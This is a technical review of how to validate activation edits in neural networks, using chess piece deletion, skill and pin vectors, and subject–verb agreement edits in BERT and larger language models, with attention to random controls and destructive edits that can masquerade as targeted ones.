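Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, are more sceptical that chess networks use the boards that probes find. They trained 24 chess networks, each with a board probe on its last layer. At that layer, the change in activations that would most improve the probe's reading was almost at right angles to the change that would most improve the predicted move. They also played against the networks, choosing legal moves that made the probe's reading as wrong as possible. This sometimes led to fewer illegal moves than letting the network choose both sides' moves. They conclude that the board has no causal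 role in most of these networks.

This evidence is weaker against the edits described here, because Balogh and Jelasity examined only the last layer and did not edit the board. Karvonen's edit at the last layer also did almost nothing, but the same kind of edit three layers earlier worked well. A network can use its board in the middle layers and still carry a readable copy to the last layer, where it no longer affects the move.

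Their other results show that the baseline for a validity test, the rate of illegal moves without any edit, depends on the opponent and the starting position. The networks trained on the most games made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary games. But an opponent that chose moves to provoke errors eventually forced an illegal move in nearly every game against most of the 24 networks. One network trained on Lichess games made an illegal move in 11 per cent of games against an opponent that moved at random, and in 50 per cent when the games began with 60 random moves.

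Some illegal moves after a deletion may therefore come from the network's weakness on unfamiliar boards. This probably explains only a small part of the 8 per cent of moves that were illegal in Karvonen's best result, because the per-game figures count any game with even one error, and a game contains many moves.

### Moves that only the deletion makes legal

A high score on the target board doesn't prove that the edit removed the piece from the internal board. The edit may only have blocked that piece's moves after the network had already computed them. The score would still be high, because nearly all the remaining moves would be legal on the target board.

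We can estimate from Karvonen's figures how well an edit would do if it only suppressed the deleted piece's moves. Of the unedited 16-layer network's moves, 40.5 per cent are legal on the target board and at most 0.1 per cent are illegal on both boards. The other 59 per cent or so are legal only on the original board, and most of these are moves by the deleted piece. If all of them were, suppressing them would leave more than 99 per cent of the remaining moves legal on the target board, compared with 92.0 per cent for the real edit. In practice, suppression would score slightly below this estimate, because deleting a piece that shields its king can make other pieces' moves illegal too.

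The Othello tests are less exposed to this problem. Those networks learned to give every legal move some probability, so Li and colleagues could count a missing legal move as an error. A network trained on human chess games may leave out a legal move just because it is bad. Choosing target boards with a different set of legal moves, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* does for Othello, is not enough either, because a deletion meets that condition by removing moves.

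Moves that become legal only after the deletion are stronger evidence, because merely ruling out moves would not produce them. Another piece can now move to the vacated square, and a queen, rook or bishop can pass through it. In Karvonen's notation, a shorter written move can also become legal. If two knights can reach d2, the move must specify which one, but after one of them is deleted, "Nd2" is enough.

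Karvonen's tables do not count such moves, but they do set limits on how many there were. After the edit, 92.0 per cent of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the target board and 85.4 per cent on the original board. Moves that are legal on both boards add equally to both figures. At least 6.6 per cent of all moves must therefore have been legal only on the target board. The most there can have been is 14.6 per cent, because that is the share of moves that were illegal on the original board. The same reasoning gives a range for each of the four groups, in per cent:

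| | Target only | Original only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 0–0.1 | 59.4–59.5 | 40.4–40.5 | 0–0.1 |
| 16 layers, edit | 6.6–14.6 | 0–8.0 | 77.4–85.4 | 0–8.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 0–0.2 | 58.8–59.0 | 40.8–41.0 | 0–0.2 |
| 8 layers, edit | 8.6–18.2 | 0–9.6 | 72.2–81.8 | 0–9.6 |

Suppression alone could raise the first figure for the 16-layer network from 0.1 to about 0.25 per cent by removing the competing moves. The edited network made at least 26 times as many, so something besides suppression must have happened.

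General damage is not a good explanation either. If the edit had made the network worse at avoiding squares that its own pieces occupy, some of its moves would land on the vacated square and count as legal on the target board. But a player often has ten or more other pieces, and moves onto their squares would be illegal on both boards. If such damage had caused the 6.6 per cent of moves that landed on the vacated square, several times as many should have landed on the other pieces' squares, but only 8.0 per cent of all moves were illegal on the target board.

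The tables do not show how much of that 8.0 per cent comes from moves legal only on the original board, which mean the deletion failed, and how much from moves legal on neither board, which suggest damage. Karvonen's code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, already checks every sampled move on both boards but totals the results separately, so one more counter would give the exact split. It would also help to test a random edit of the same length, which his table does not include.

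Davis and colleagues give no average for the probe edit on the original board, so their averages do not allow a similar calculation. Their score is also less suited to the purpose because, when it covers only the starting square, a deletion adds a legal token only if it frees a piece that previously could not move. At the start of the game, for example, removing White's pawn on e2 allows the bishop on f1, the queen on d1 and the king on e1 to move. Suppression would leave the probability of those three squares close to zero, so a rise there would be good evidence of a real deletion. For most later positions, the score of 0.888 cannot distinguish the two explanations.

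The results by layer are evidence against the simplest form of suppression, for the same reason as in Othello. An edit that directly lowered the probability of the deleted piece's moves should also work at the last layer, and Karvonen's edit did not. The edit could still suppress the moves indirectly, by disrupting an earlier stage at which the network selects a piece to move.

One example from Davis and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it edits pieces other than the one whose moves should disappear. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave 75.8 per cent of its probability to White's pawn on e4, which can capture the black pawn on d5. The edit moved the black pawn on d5 back to d7 and the one on e7 forward to e5, which blocked the white pawn and left it nothing to capture. The network then gave the e4 pawn almost no probability and gave 76 per cent to the pawn on d2. The edit contained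 no vector for e4, so the later layers must have derived the change from the positions of the black pawns.

Even here, legality is an incomplete test. The target board, reached after e2e4 e7e5, is one of the most common positions in chess, and most players continue by moving the knight on g1. The network strongly favors moving the d2 pawn, which is legal but unusual, and this may mean that the edited state does not fully match the real position. Running the unedited network on e2e4 e7e5 and comparing the two sets of probabilities would show whether it does.

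## Changing a chess model's strength and its view of pinned pieces

Deleting a piece changes which moves are legal, so the rules of chess can help show whether the deletion worked. Playing strength doesn't affect which moves are legal, so when an edit is meant to make a network play better or worse, the original and target states have the same legal moves. Illegal moves can still reveal heavy damage, but legal moves don't show that the edit changed the network's playing strength as intended.

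### A vector for playing strength

Karvonen trained his two networks on games between people of very different ability. A network can predict the next move better if it estimates how good the players are. He trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time for the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3 per cent for a network with random weights.

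To build a skill vector, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, between turns 25 and 35, and took the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{h}_{\text{weak}}$$

Adding *v* should make the network predict a stronger player's moves, and subtracting it should make the network predict a weaker player's. Karvonen applied the edit at every character of the game record, and it worked at all stages of the game.

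He accepted an edit only if more than 98 per cent of the network's moves stayed legal. This threshold excludes edits that wreck the notation but allows milder damage. At exactly 98 per cent, a player would have about a 45 per cent chance (0.98⁴⁰) of making 40 moves without an illegal one. For the unedited 16-layer network, at 99.8 per cent, the chance is about 92 per cent.

Each version then played 5,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly the level of a player rated 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. These are the win rates in per cent, with a draw counting as half a win:

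| | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard board | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, standard board | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, randomised board | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, randomised board | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

On standard boards, the 16-layer network gained only 2.7 percentage points. That is about three standard errors for samples of this size, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it. Karvonen thinks there was little room to improve, because the average player in the training games was already better than the network.

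The gain may be larger on randomised boards because the network plays below its ability there. People who open with 20 random moves are usually weak players, so a network that predicts human games should continue with weak moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as the work of weak players. Adding the vector would then restore some of the ability the network wasn't using.

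### Why a gain is better evidence than a loss

Damaging a network can easily make it play worse. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*), and often only a few of them are good. An edit that makes the choice among them more haphazard will make the network win fewer games, even if every move stays legal. To make it win more games, an edit has to shift the choice towards better moves in thousands of positions, which general disruption is very unlikely to do. Karvonen's 43.2 per cent is therefore much stronger evidence that the network represents skill than his 11.9 per cent is.

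The edits that lowered playing strength were also larger than those that raised it. In the 16-layer network, Karvonen added the vector at five layers (11 to 15) but subtracted it at fifteen (1 to 15). In the 8-layer network, he subtracted twice as much of it as he added, and at five layers instead of four.

The loss could still be genuine, and records of human games could be used to check. If subtracting the vector makes the network represent a weak player, it should predict weak players' moves better than before and strong players' moves worse. A damaged network would predict both worse. The game records would serve the same purpose as the rules do for piece deletion, because they give different expected outputs for the original and target states.

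An edit might also raise the win rate on randomised boards just by erasing the network's low estimate of the players' skill, without making the network represent a strong player. A researcher could test this by setting the activations' component along *v* to its average over all games. If that alone raised the win rate to about 43 per cent, the gain would not require the vector to install a high skill level.

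Matched random directions would have to go through the same search for the best settings as *v* and meet the same requirement for legal moves. They would show how much of the loss comes from a disturbance of that size alone and how much of the gain comes from the search. Neither Karvonen's paper nor *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* reports such a control. Karvonen did try a second skill vector, taken from the probe's weights, which raised the 16-layer network's win rate on randomised boards to 42.2 per cent. This makes it less likely that the gain was an accident of one particular vector.

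### Gains on positions chosen because the network fails

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) did run a random control for a similar edit. They studied Maia-2, a transformer that takes a board and a player's rating and predicts the move a human with that rating would make. They used positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at the highest.

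Probes identified 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96 per cent accuracy at every rating setting. This supports Karvonen's idea that a network imitating a weak player still has the information it needs to play better. Jiao and colleagues then amplified sparse-autoencoder features associated with the concept that mattered in each position. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they amplified randomly chosen features. The edit did not weaken play at ratings from 1800 to 1999, where the share rose slightly, from 89.4 to 90.7 per cent.

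On another measure, the random features did surprisingly well. At the settings where unedited Maia-2 went wrong, 93.7 per cent of its moves failed to deal with the relevant concept, for example by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece. Editing random features lowered this to 83.8 per cent, and editing concept features lowered it to 48.6 per cent. Maia-2 fails in these positions, so almost any change of move might be an improvement. Nearly ten points of the 45-point drop with concept features therefore did not come from the concepts.

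This problem can be much larger. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on puzzles with one clearly winning move. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not at the end. They suspected that the last layers favour safe play, and when they steered against that preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

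But 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles are still solved just before the network's last feed-forward step. Reading out the move at that point is equivalent to deleting that step, so a purely destructive edit that doesn't target safety would recover almost as many. Removing the whole last layer also lowers the network's tournament rating from 2268 to 1670. A gain on positions where the network fails is therefore weaker evidence than a gain in ordinary play. Sandmann and colleagues also support their explanation with the finding that 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and that the network usually plays a quiet move instead.

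The network also plays badly on Karvonen's randomised boards, though he measured success over whole games, so one lucky change of move has little effect on the result. Even so, the lack of a random control matters more for the large gain on those boards than for the small gain on standard boards.

### Editing a pin

In an absolute pin, a single piece blocks an enemy queen, rook or bishop from attacking its king. The pinned piece may not leave the line between the attacker and the king, because that would expose the king to capture. A pinned knight therefore cannot move at all, but a pinned rook can sometimes slide along the line.

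*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) tests whether a chess network represents such pins and uses them. The network is the largest from Ruoss and colleagues, with 270 million parameters, and it plays without searching through future moves. A linear probe on its activations detected pins much better than three baselines. The first baseline was a probe on a bitboard, which lists the piece on each square, to check that the network adds something to its input. The second used an untrained network, and the third used random labels, which a probe could match only by memorising them.

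The edit uses a mean difference, as Karvonen's skill vector does, but this kind of edit usually compares positions with and without a feature rather than strong and weak players. Editing along the pin direction clearly changed the network's estimate of who was winning.

As a placebo, the study then used the direction for a broader concept, a king on the same line as an enemy queen, rook or bishop, with or without a pin. At equal length, the placebo changed the network's estimate more than the pin direction did. The two directions are nearly at right angles, so the pin edit contained little of the alignment direction. The estimate apparently responds to both pins and alignment, and more strongly to alignment.

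This doesn't mean the pin edit was destructive. A king on the same line as an enemy rook is often in some danger even without a pin, so a good estimate should depend on alignment. But the size of the change is no longer evidence that the network uses pins in particular. A random-direction control could not have shown this, and the study lists such controls among the kinds of evidence that can overstate an effect on behaviour. A placebo further from king safety, such as one for pawn structure, would show whether any meaningful direction changes the estimate.

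Vectors for different chess tactics can also have overlapping effects. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, built separate vectors for pins, forks (one piece attacks two others) and skewers (a valuable piece must move and expose the one behind it). They used a network that imitates players rated 1500, and measured how much the vectors raised the log-probability of each puzzle's solution. A tactic's own vector raised it by 0.40 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 1.5. All three vectors together raised it by 0.80. The other two vectors therefore added about as much as the tactic's own, perhaps because all three encourage forcing moves in general.

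### A new estimate but the same move

The pin study also found that the edit rarely changed the move that the network recommended, even though it often changed its estimate. This is possible because of how the network selects a move. It takes a board *s* and one candidate move *a*, and predicts which of 128 equal ranges contains the chance of winning after that move. A program repeats this for every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected value:

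$$\hat{a}(s) = \underset{a \,\in\, \text{legal}(s)}{\arg\max} \; \hat{Q}(s, a)$$

Each range is 100/128 ≈ 0.78 percentage points wide. If the best move has an expected value of 62.4 per cent and the second best 60.9 per cent, an edit that lowers both by one point moves each value into a different range, but the network still recommends the same move. An edit that shifted every move's value equally could change the range in every position without ever affecting play. How often the range changes is therefore weak evidence of whether the network would play differently.

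A low rate of changed moves is also hard to interpret by itself, because many pins don't affect the best move. A researcher could estimate what a perfect edit would do by removing the pin from the actual board position and running the unedited network on it. If the recommended move changes about as rarely as it does after the edit, the edit could still be targeted. If it changes much more often, the edit failed to reproduce the effect of removing a real pin.

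As with piece deletion, the edit had the most effect at a different layer from the one where the probe worked best, both in this network and in a smaller 9-million-parameter version.

### When software discards illegal moves

The network of Ruoss and colleagues scores only moves from a list that a separate program makes from the real board, so legality cannot show whether an edit to a pin worked or did damage. In principle, legality should be an excellent test for pins, because removing the pin on a knight from the network's internal state makes the knight's moves legal on the target board although they are illegal on the real one. But those moves are not on the list, so the network cannot choose them however well the edit works. It cannot make any other illegal move either, even if the edit has completely scrambled its estimates, so legality stays at 100 per cent.

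Removing the list would not solve the problem for this kind of network. When Ruoss and colleagues removed it, the highest-scoring move was legal in 0 per cent of opening positions, 0.5 per cent of ordinary test positions and 10.5 per cent of puzzles. Training never gave the network values for illegal moves, so its scores for them are arbitrary.

They also trained a version that directly predicts the move Stockfish would choose. Without the list, its top move was legal between 99.5 and 100 per cent of the time, so it would suit a legality test much better. After an edit that removes a pin, the probability this version assigns to the pinned piece's moves should rise.

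Leela Chess Zero has the same limitation. Sandmann and colleagues describe its output as a distribution over legal moves. The network computes a score for every possible move. In a newer version, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), these scores form a 64-by-64 table that is then restricted to legal moves. An edit can therefore make Leela play badly, but it can't make Leela play an illegal move.

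Legality is a more useful test when a model has to write out its own moves. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) studied a chess-playing language model that computes several vectors, called latent thoughts, before it gives a move. Its moves were legal 48 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 61 per cent afterwards. Replacing the latent thoughts with random noise of matching size left performance unchanged, but replacing them with zeros reduced legality to 1 per cent before reinforcement learning and 9 per cent after. The noise also contains no information about the board, so losing that information cannot explain the drop. The zeros probably did damage because they are off-distribution.

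### Making the same edit somewhere else

Researchers need a different way to detect general damage in Leela. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether the network considers future moves by comparing an edit in one place with the same kind of edit in others. Leela's network has a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares, so they could edit one square at a time. They used puzzles whose solution was at least three moves long, counting both players' moves.

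They first changed the board slightly, such as by adding or removing a piece, so that the best move was different. They then patched activations from this altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell. For a move with probability *p*, the log odds are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. Damage can easily lower the probability of the right move too, so this fall would mean little without a comparison with other squares. The comparison used 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which should matter anyway. Patching the most sensitive of the 61, picked separately for each puzzle, lowered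 the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Another experiment edited an attention head, a component that moves information between squares. Each of the head's entries sets how much information passes from one square to another. Zeroing the entry from the third move's square to the first move's square had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. The control was by far the larger edit, so the amount of change cannot explain the result.

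Leela also has heads that mostly link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's square in the heads for the piece that makes that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

These controls match the kind of edit, but not always its size. Altering the board may change the activations on the third move's square more than those on most other squares, so patching would make a larger change there. Measuring the size of each change would show how much of the difference between 1.88 and 0.55 this explains. The attention experiment does not have this weakness.

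*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the patching analysis to longer sequences of moves. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* interprets the original evidence differently. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects, so the third move's square can affect the probability of the correct move even when the network plays something else.

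Comparing the same edit at different places in a network also doesn't reveal what the edited component does. *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that one attention head in the chess network Maia-3 evaluates knight moves in general and mainly suppresses pointless ones. Removing this head lowered the score of knight forks by 2.78, while removing any other head in the same layer changed it by at most 0.14. That comparison alone would suggest that the head detects forks, but removing it changed the score of pawn forks by only 0.10 and raised the score of pointless knight moves by 0.78.

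## Changing grammatical structure and watching verb agreement

A language model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its ungrammatical choices are visible, unlike Leela's illegal moves, which software filters out using a list of legal ones. But most sentences can continue in many ways, and few of these are plainly wrong. Subject–verb agreement is strict enough for a validity test, because a present-tense English verb has to match its subject in number.

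The rule is most useful when the subject isn't the nearest noun. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the words "the officers love" form a relative clause, which describes "skater". The verb "is" comes after that clause, so it agrees with "skater" and not with "officers". To choose "is", a model has to keep track of where the clause ends. If an edit made the model represent the verb's position as still inside the clause, the verb should become "are" to agree with "officers". No grammatical English sentence matches this target state, just as no game reaches some of the edited Othello boards, but the rule still determines the form of the verb.

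### Finding the clause boundary and reflecting it

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) made this edit in BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words. Their method, AlterRep, first finds where BERT represents whether a word is inside a relative clause.

1. Record the activations of words in template sentences, and label each word as inside or outside a relative clause. "Book" is inside one in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".
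2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights give a direction *w*₁.
3. Remove the component along *w*₁ from every vector, and train a new classifier on what is left. This gives *w*₂.
4. Repeat until there are eight directions.

The eight directions are at right angles to each other and span a subspace of BERT-base's 768 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues put every verb in the training sentences in the past tense to keep singular and plural verb forms out of this subspace. The edit is therefore meant to change only the clause boundary, and BERT's later layers have to compute the effect on the verb.

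If each *w*ᵢ has length 1, the two versions of the edit are

$$h^{\pm} = h^{N} \pm \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} |c_i|\, w_i, \qquad c_i = w_i^{\top} h$$

Here *h* is the activation vector at the hidden verb, *c*ᵢ is its component along *w*ᵢ, and *h*ᴺ is the part of *h* outside the subspace. All eight classifiers classify *h*⁺ as inside the clause and *h*⁻ as outside it. With α = 1, a component that has to change sign keeps its magnitude. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, so a component of −0.5 becomes +2 in *h*⁺ and −2 in *h*⁻.

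In this example, the first edit moves the component by 2.5 and the second by 1.5. When all eight classifiers correctly place the verb outside the clause, the edit towards "inside" is five-thirds as long as the edit towards "outside".

### Opposite errors from opposite signs

The rule predicts a different result for each kind of sentence:

| Sentence | Edit towards "inside" | Edit towards "outside" |
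|---|---|---|
| The two nouns differ in number | More errors | Fewer errors |
| The two nouns match in number | No change | No change |
| No relative clause | No change | No change |

General damage to BERT's grasp of number would probably raise errors in all three rows and with both edits.

Ravfogel and colleagues edited one layer at a time and measured errors on sentences whose hidden verb was "is" or "are". They defined the error probability as the probability of the wrong verb divided by the combined probability of both verbs. In BERT-base, the prediction for nouns that differ in number held only in some of the middle layers (5 to 8 of 12). The edit towards "inside" raised the error probability from 8 per cent to as much as 22 per cent, at layer 7. Even then, BERT gave the correct verb the higher probability in most sentences. The edit towards "outside" lowered the error probability by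 at most 2 percentage points, at layer 6, and the error bars overlapped, but the low starting value left little room for improvement.

On sentences where BERT had first preferred the wrong verb, the edit towards "outside" lowered the error by up to 16 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, as with chess positions chosen because the network fails, since an edit that merely blurred the difference between singular and plural would also lower the error. Blurring would lower it whether the edit was towards "outside" or "inside", so ruling out blurring requires showing that an edit towards "inside" doesn't lower the error on the same sentences.

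The other two rows of the table also matched the predictions, showing no significant change. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. As in the board games, probes could detect the information even where editing it had no effect. They identified relative clauses with over 90 per cent accuracy in every layer of BERT-base. With very strong edits (α = 8), errors also rose somewhat in sentences without a relative clause, which suggests damage.

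As a control, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten random subspaces. In BERT-base, these edits barely changed the error probability, and the changes did not follow the predictions. However, the control matches the number of dimensions but not the length of the edit. The formula enlarges the part of *h* that lies in the subspace, and eight random directions may contain less of *h* than eight trained ones, which would make the random edits smaller.

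The length of a random edit also depends on the size of the model. A random subspace of *m* dimensions contains on average *m*/*d* of the squared length of a vector with *d* dimensions. With α = 4, each component changes by three or five times its size, so the whole edit moves the vector by roughly

$$4.1\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

times its own length. With eight dimensions, this comes to 42 per cent in BERT-base and 73 per cent in BERT-mini, which has 256 dimensions. It may explain why random subspaces had larger effects in the smaller BERT models. In those models, the edit towards "inside" did better than the random edits only at one or two layers, and in the smallest it did so at none. In BERT-large, the prediction held in layers 12 to 17 out of 24.

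### Removing directions at random

Random directions can do enormous damage if an edit removes enough of them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used the same repeated projection to erase a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, and then measured how well BERT still predicted words. In the control, they removed the same number of random directions. These are the accuracies in per cent, compared with about 94 per cent before any removal:

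| Property erased | Directions removed | Random removal | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 738 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, fine categories | 585 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 264 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.75 | 94.21 |

Erasing grammatical relations removes 738 of 768 directions and lowers accuracy by 87 percentage points. Removing as many random directions lowers it by 82 points, so nearly all of the loss could come from having only 30 directions left. The large drop alone is therefore not strong evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Erasing the broad parts of speech gives much better evidence, because random removal accounts for only 4 or 5 of the 32 points lost. Erasing phrase boundaries does no harm, although a probe can read them with 85 per cent accuracy.

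Targeted removal may erase more than the intended property, even when it does more harm than random removal. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased property back as an extra input and retrained the output step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech, to 97.26 per cent, but reached only 73.78 per cent for grammatical relations, so that edit had also removed information that the property doesn't cover.

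### Swapping one direction between two sentences

Neither of these methods uses the model's predictions to choose its directions. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared methods of this kind with one that does. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, each made of pairs of correct sentences that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" continues with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The edit runs the model on the first sentence, called the base, and copies one component of the activations from the second, called the source:

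$$h' = h_b + (a^{\top} h_s - a^{\top} h_b)\, a$$

The vectors *h*_b and *h*_s come from the base and the source, and *a* is a unit vector. The formula amounts to activation patching along the single direction *a*.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why the direction matters with a small network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting activations, and checks whether the sum is above 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the activations (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Suppose we want an internal edit to have the effect of changing the first input from 0 to 1. Copying the first activation from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54, so the output stays "false".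 Copying the component along *a* = (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), and the output correctly becomes "true".

Their method, distributed alignment search, finds such directions by gradient descent. In CausalGym, it starts from a random *a* and adjusts it to minimise

$$-\sum \log p_a(y_s \mid b, s)$$

where *y*_s is the right next word for the source sentence, and *p*_a is the model's probability for it after the swap. The other methods take *a* from a probe's weights, for example, or from the difference between the average activations of the two kinds of sentence.

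Arora and colleagues score each swap with the log odds-ratio, where *y*_b is the right word for the base sentence, and *p* and *p*′ are the probabilities before and after the edit:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

A score of 0 means no effect. They take the best position in the sentence at each layer and average over layers and tasks. These are the results for the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters:

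| Method | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random vector | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A score of 9.95 means that the edit multiplied the odds in favour of the source's word by about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe. However, the published scores understate the probe's performance. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that the released code swaps the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, probes and differences of means scored much higher on those tasks, though alignment search still scored highest at all five model sizes they re-ran.

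### Arbitrary answers and the low bar of a random vector

The last column of the table comes from a control task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced such tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Arora and colleagues kept the sentence pairs but replaced the right answers with arbitrary words, with "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". Nothing in English grammar connects these words to the sentences, so a method that only finds grammatical features should fail on this task.

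Arora and colleagues subtract the control score from the real one and call the difference selectivity. (Canby and colleagues use the same word for how well an edit spares other facts.) Alignment search has a selectivity of 2.48, lower than the probe's 3.79. The alignment search figure is based on the largest difference at any position in each layer, so at the positions where the method scored 9.95, its control score must have averaged at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47. This means it could achieve three quarters of its score with words that have nothing to do with the sentence.

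The reversed ranking does not prove that the probe's direction is better. A probe's direction depends only on how the sentences are grouped, so changing the answer words to "dog" and "give" does not affect it. The control therefore mainly penalises methods that use the model's output. *Perturbation* (2026) raises the same concern about methods trained and tested on the same metric, which may recover the researcher's hypothesis instead of the model's representation.

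A random vector is a very easy control to beat for a method that optimises its score. To a first approximation, swapping along a direction *a* changes the log odds by

$$(g^{\top} a)(a^{\top} \Delta)$$

where *g* is the gradient of the log odds and Δ = *h*_s − *h*_b. Averaged over all directions in *D* dimensions, this is *g*ᵀΔ/*D*. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, a random direction therefore transfers on average one thousandth of what copying the whole vector would. It is not a matched random direction either, because the swap moves the state only by the small part of Δ that lies along *a*. Random vectors would score close to zero even if the model represented grammar very clearly, and an optimiser can easily do better even if the model represents nothing. Arora and colleagues found that alignment search has an effect in a model that has only just been initialised. Sutter and colleagues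 (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, matched the intended outputs over 80 per cent of the time in randomly initialised models, using a more flexible, non-linear version of the search.

Copying the whole activation vector is a much better standard, since it needs no training and transfers everything the source run computed at that position. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that alignment search typically scores 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-vector copying on CausalGym. Copying part of the vector can have a larger effect than copying all of it if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In their example, Δ = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1). Copying the whole vector has an effect of 1, while copying along the direction halfway between Δ and *g* has an effect of 1.21 and copying the remaining direction has an effect of −0.21.

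The excess also appears in verb agreement. Tanyel and Ayvaz made sentence pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and applied the swap to the last state before the output. In the typical task, alignment search moved the log odds 1.20 to 2.14 times as far as replacing the whole sentence did, depending on the model. An ideal targeted edit would make the model behave as it does on the source sentence, and no more strongly. When they changed the training objective to aim for this effect, the result was typically within 3 per cent of it. The excess therefore comes mostly from the objective, and a larger score is not by itself stronger evidence that the edit is targeted.

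### When both verbs become unlikely

The error probability in AlterRep and the log odds-ratio in CausalGym both compare two words and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. An edit that makes both words very unlikely can therefore get a perfect score. Here is an invented example, in which the edit should change "is" to "are":

| | "is" | "are" | Total | Share of "are" | Log odds-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
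| No edit | 0.6000 | 0.0500 | 0.6500 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Targeted edit | 0.0500 | 0.6000 | 0.6500 | 0.92 | 4.97 |
| Destructive edit | 0.0005 | 0.0060 | 0.0065 | 0.92 | 4.97 |

Each score is the same for both edits, but the total differs because the destructive edit leaves more than 99 per cent of the probability on other words.

A lower total does not always mean damage, because an edit to the clause boundary might also make "were" or "have" more likely, and both would be correct for a plural subject. It helps to sort the other words by the same rule, with plural verbs valid for the target state, singular verbs valid for the original, and words that cannot stand in that position valid for neither. When the edit copies activations from another sentence, the unedited model's output on that sentence also shows what total to expect.

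AlterRep's comparison sentences do not remove this weakness, because Ravfogel and colleagues scored them with the same ratio. An edit that lowered the probabilities of "is" and "are" by the same factor in those sentences would appear to have no effect. Alignment search has some protection because its objective rewards a high probability for the source's word, not just a higher probability than the other word's. Elazar and colleagues avoided the problem by also measuring how much the probabilities of all words changed. By that measure, erasing broad parts of speech had about nine times the effect of random removal (3.21 against 0.36).

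### Agreement in larger models

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) edited verb agreement in six models, including Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The method is designed to find directions along which the activations vary a lot and which strongly affect the choice of verb. In every model, a single direction was enough to control agreement. The edit reflects the activations along this direction, much as AlterRep does.

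The metric is the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher plural-verb score than a singular one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was between 0.81 and 0.93 before the reflection and between 0.02 and 0.09 after it. An edit that only destroyed information about number would have brought it to about 0.5.

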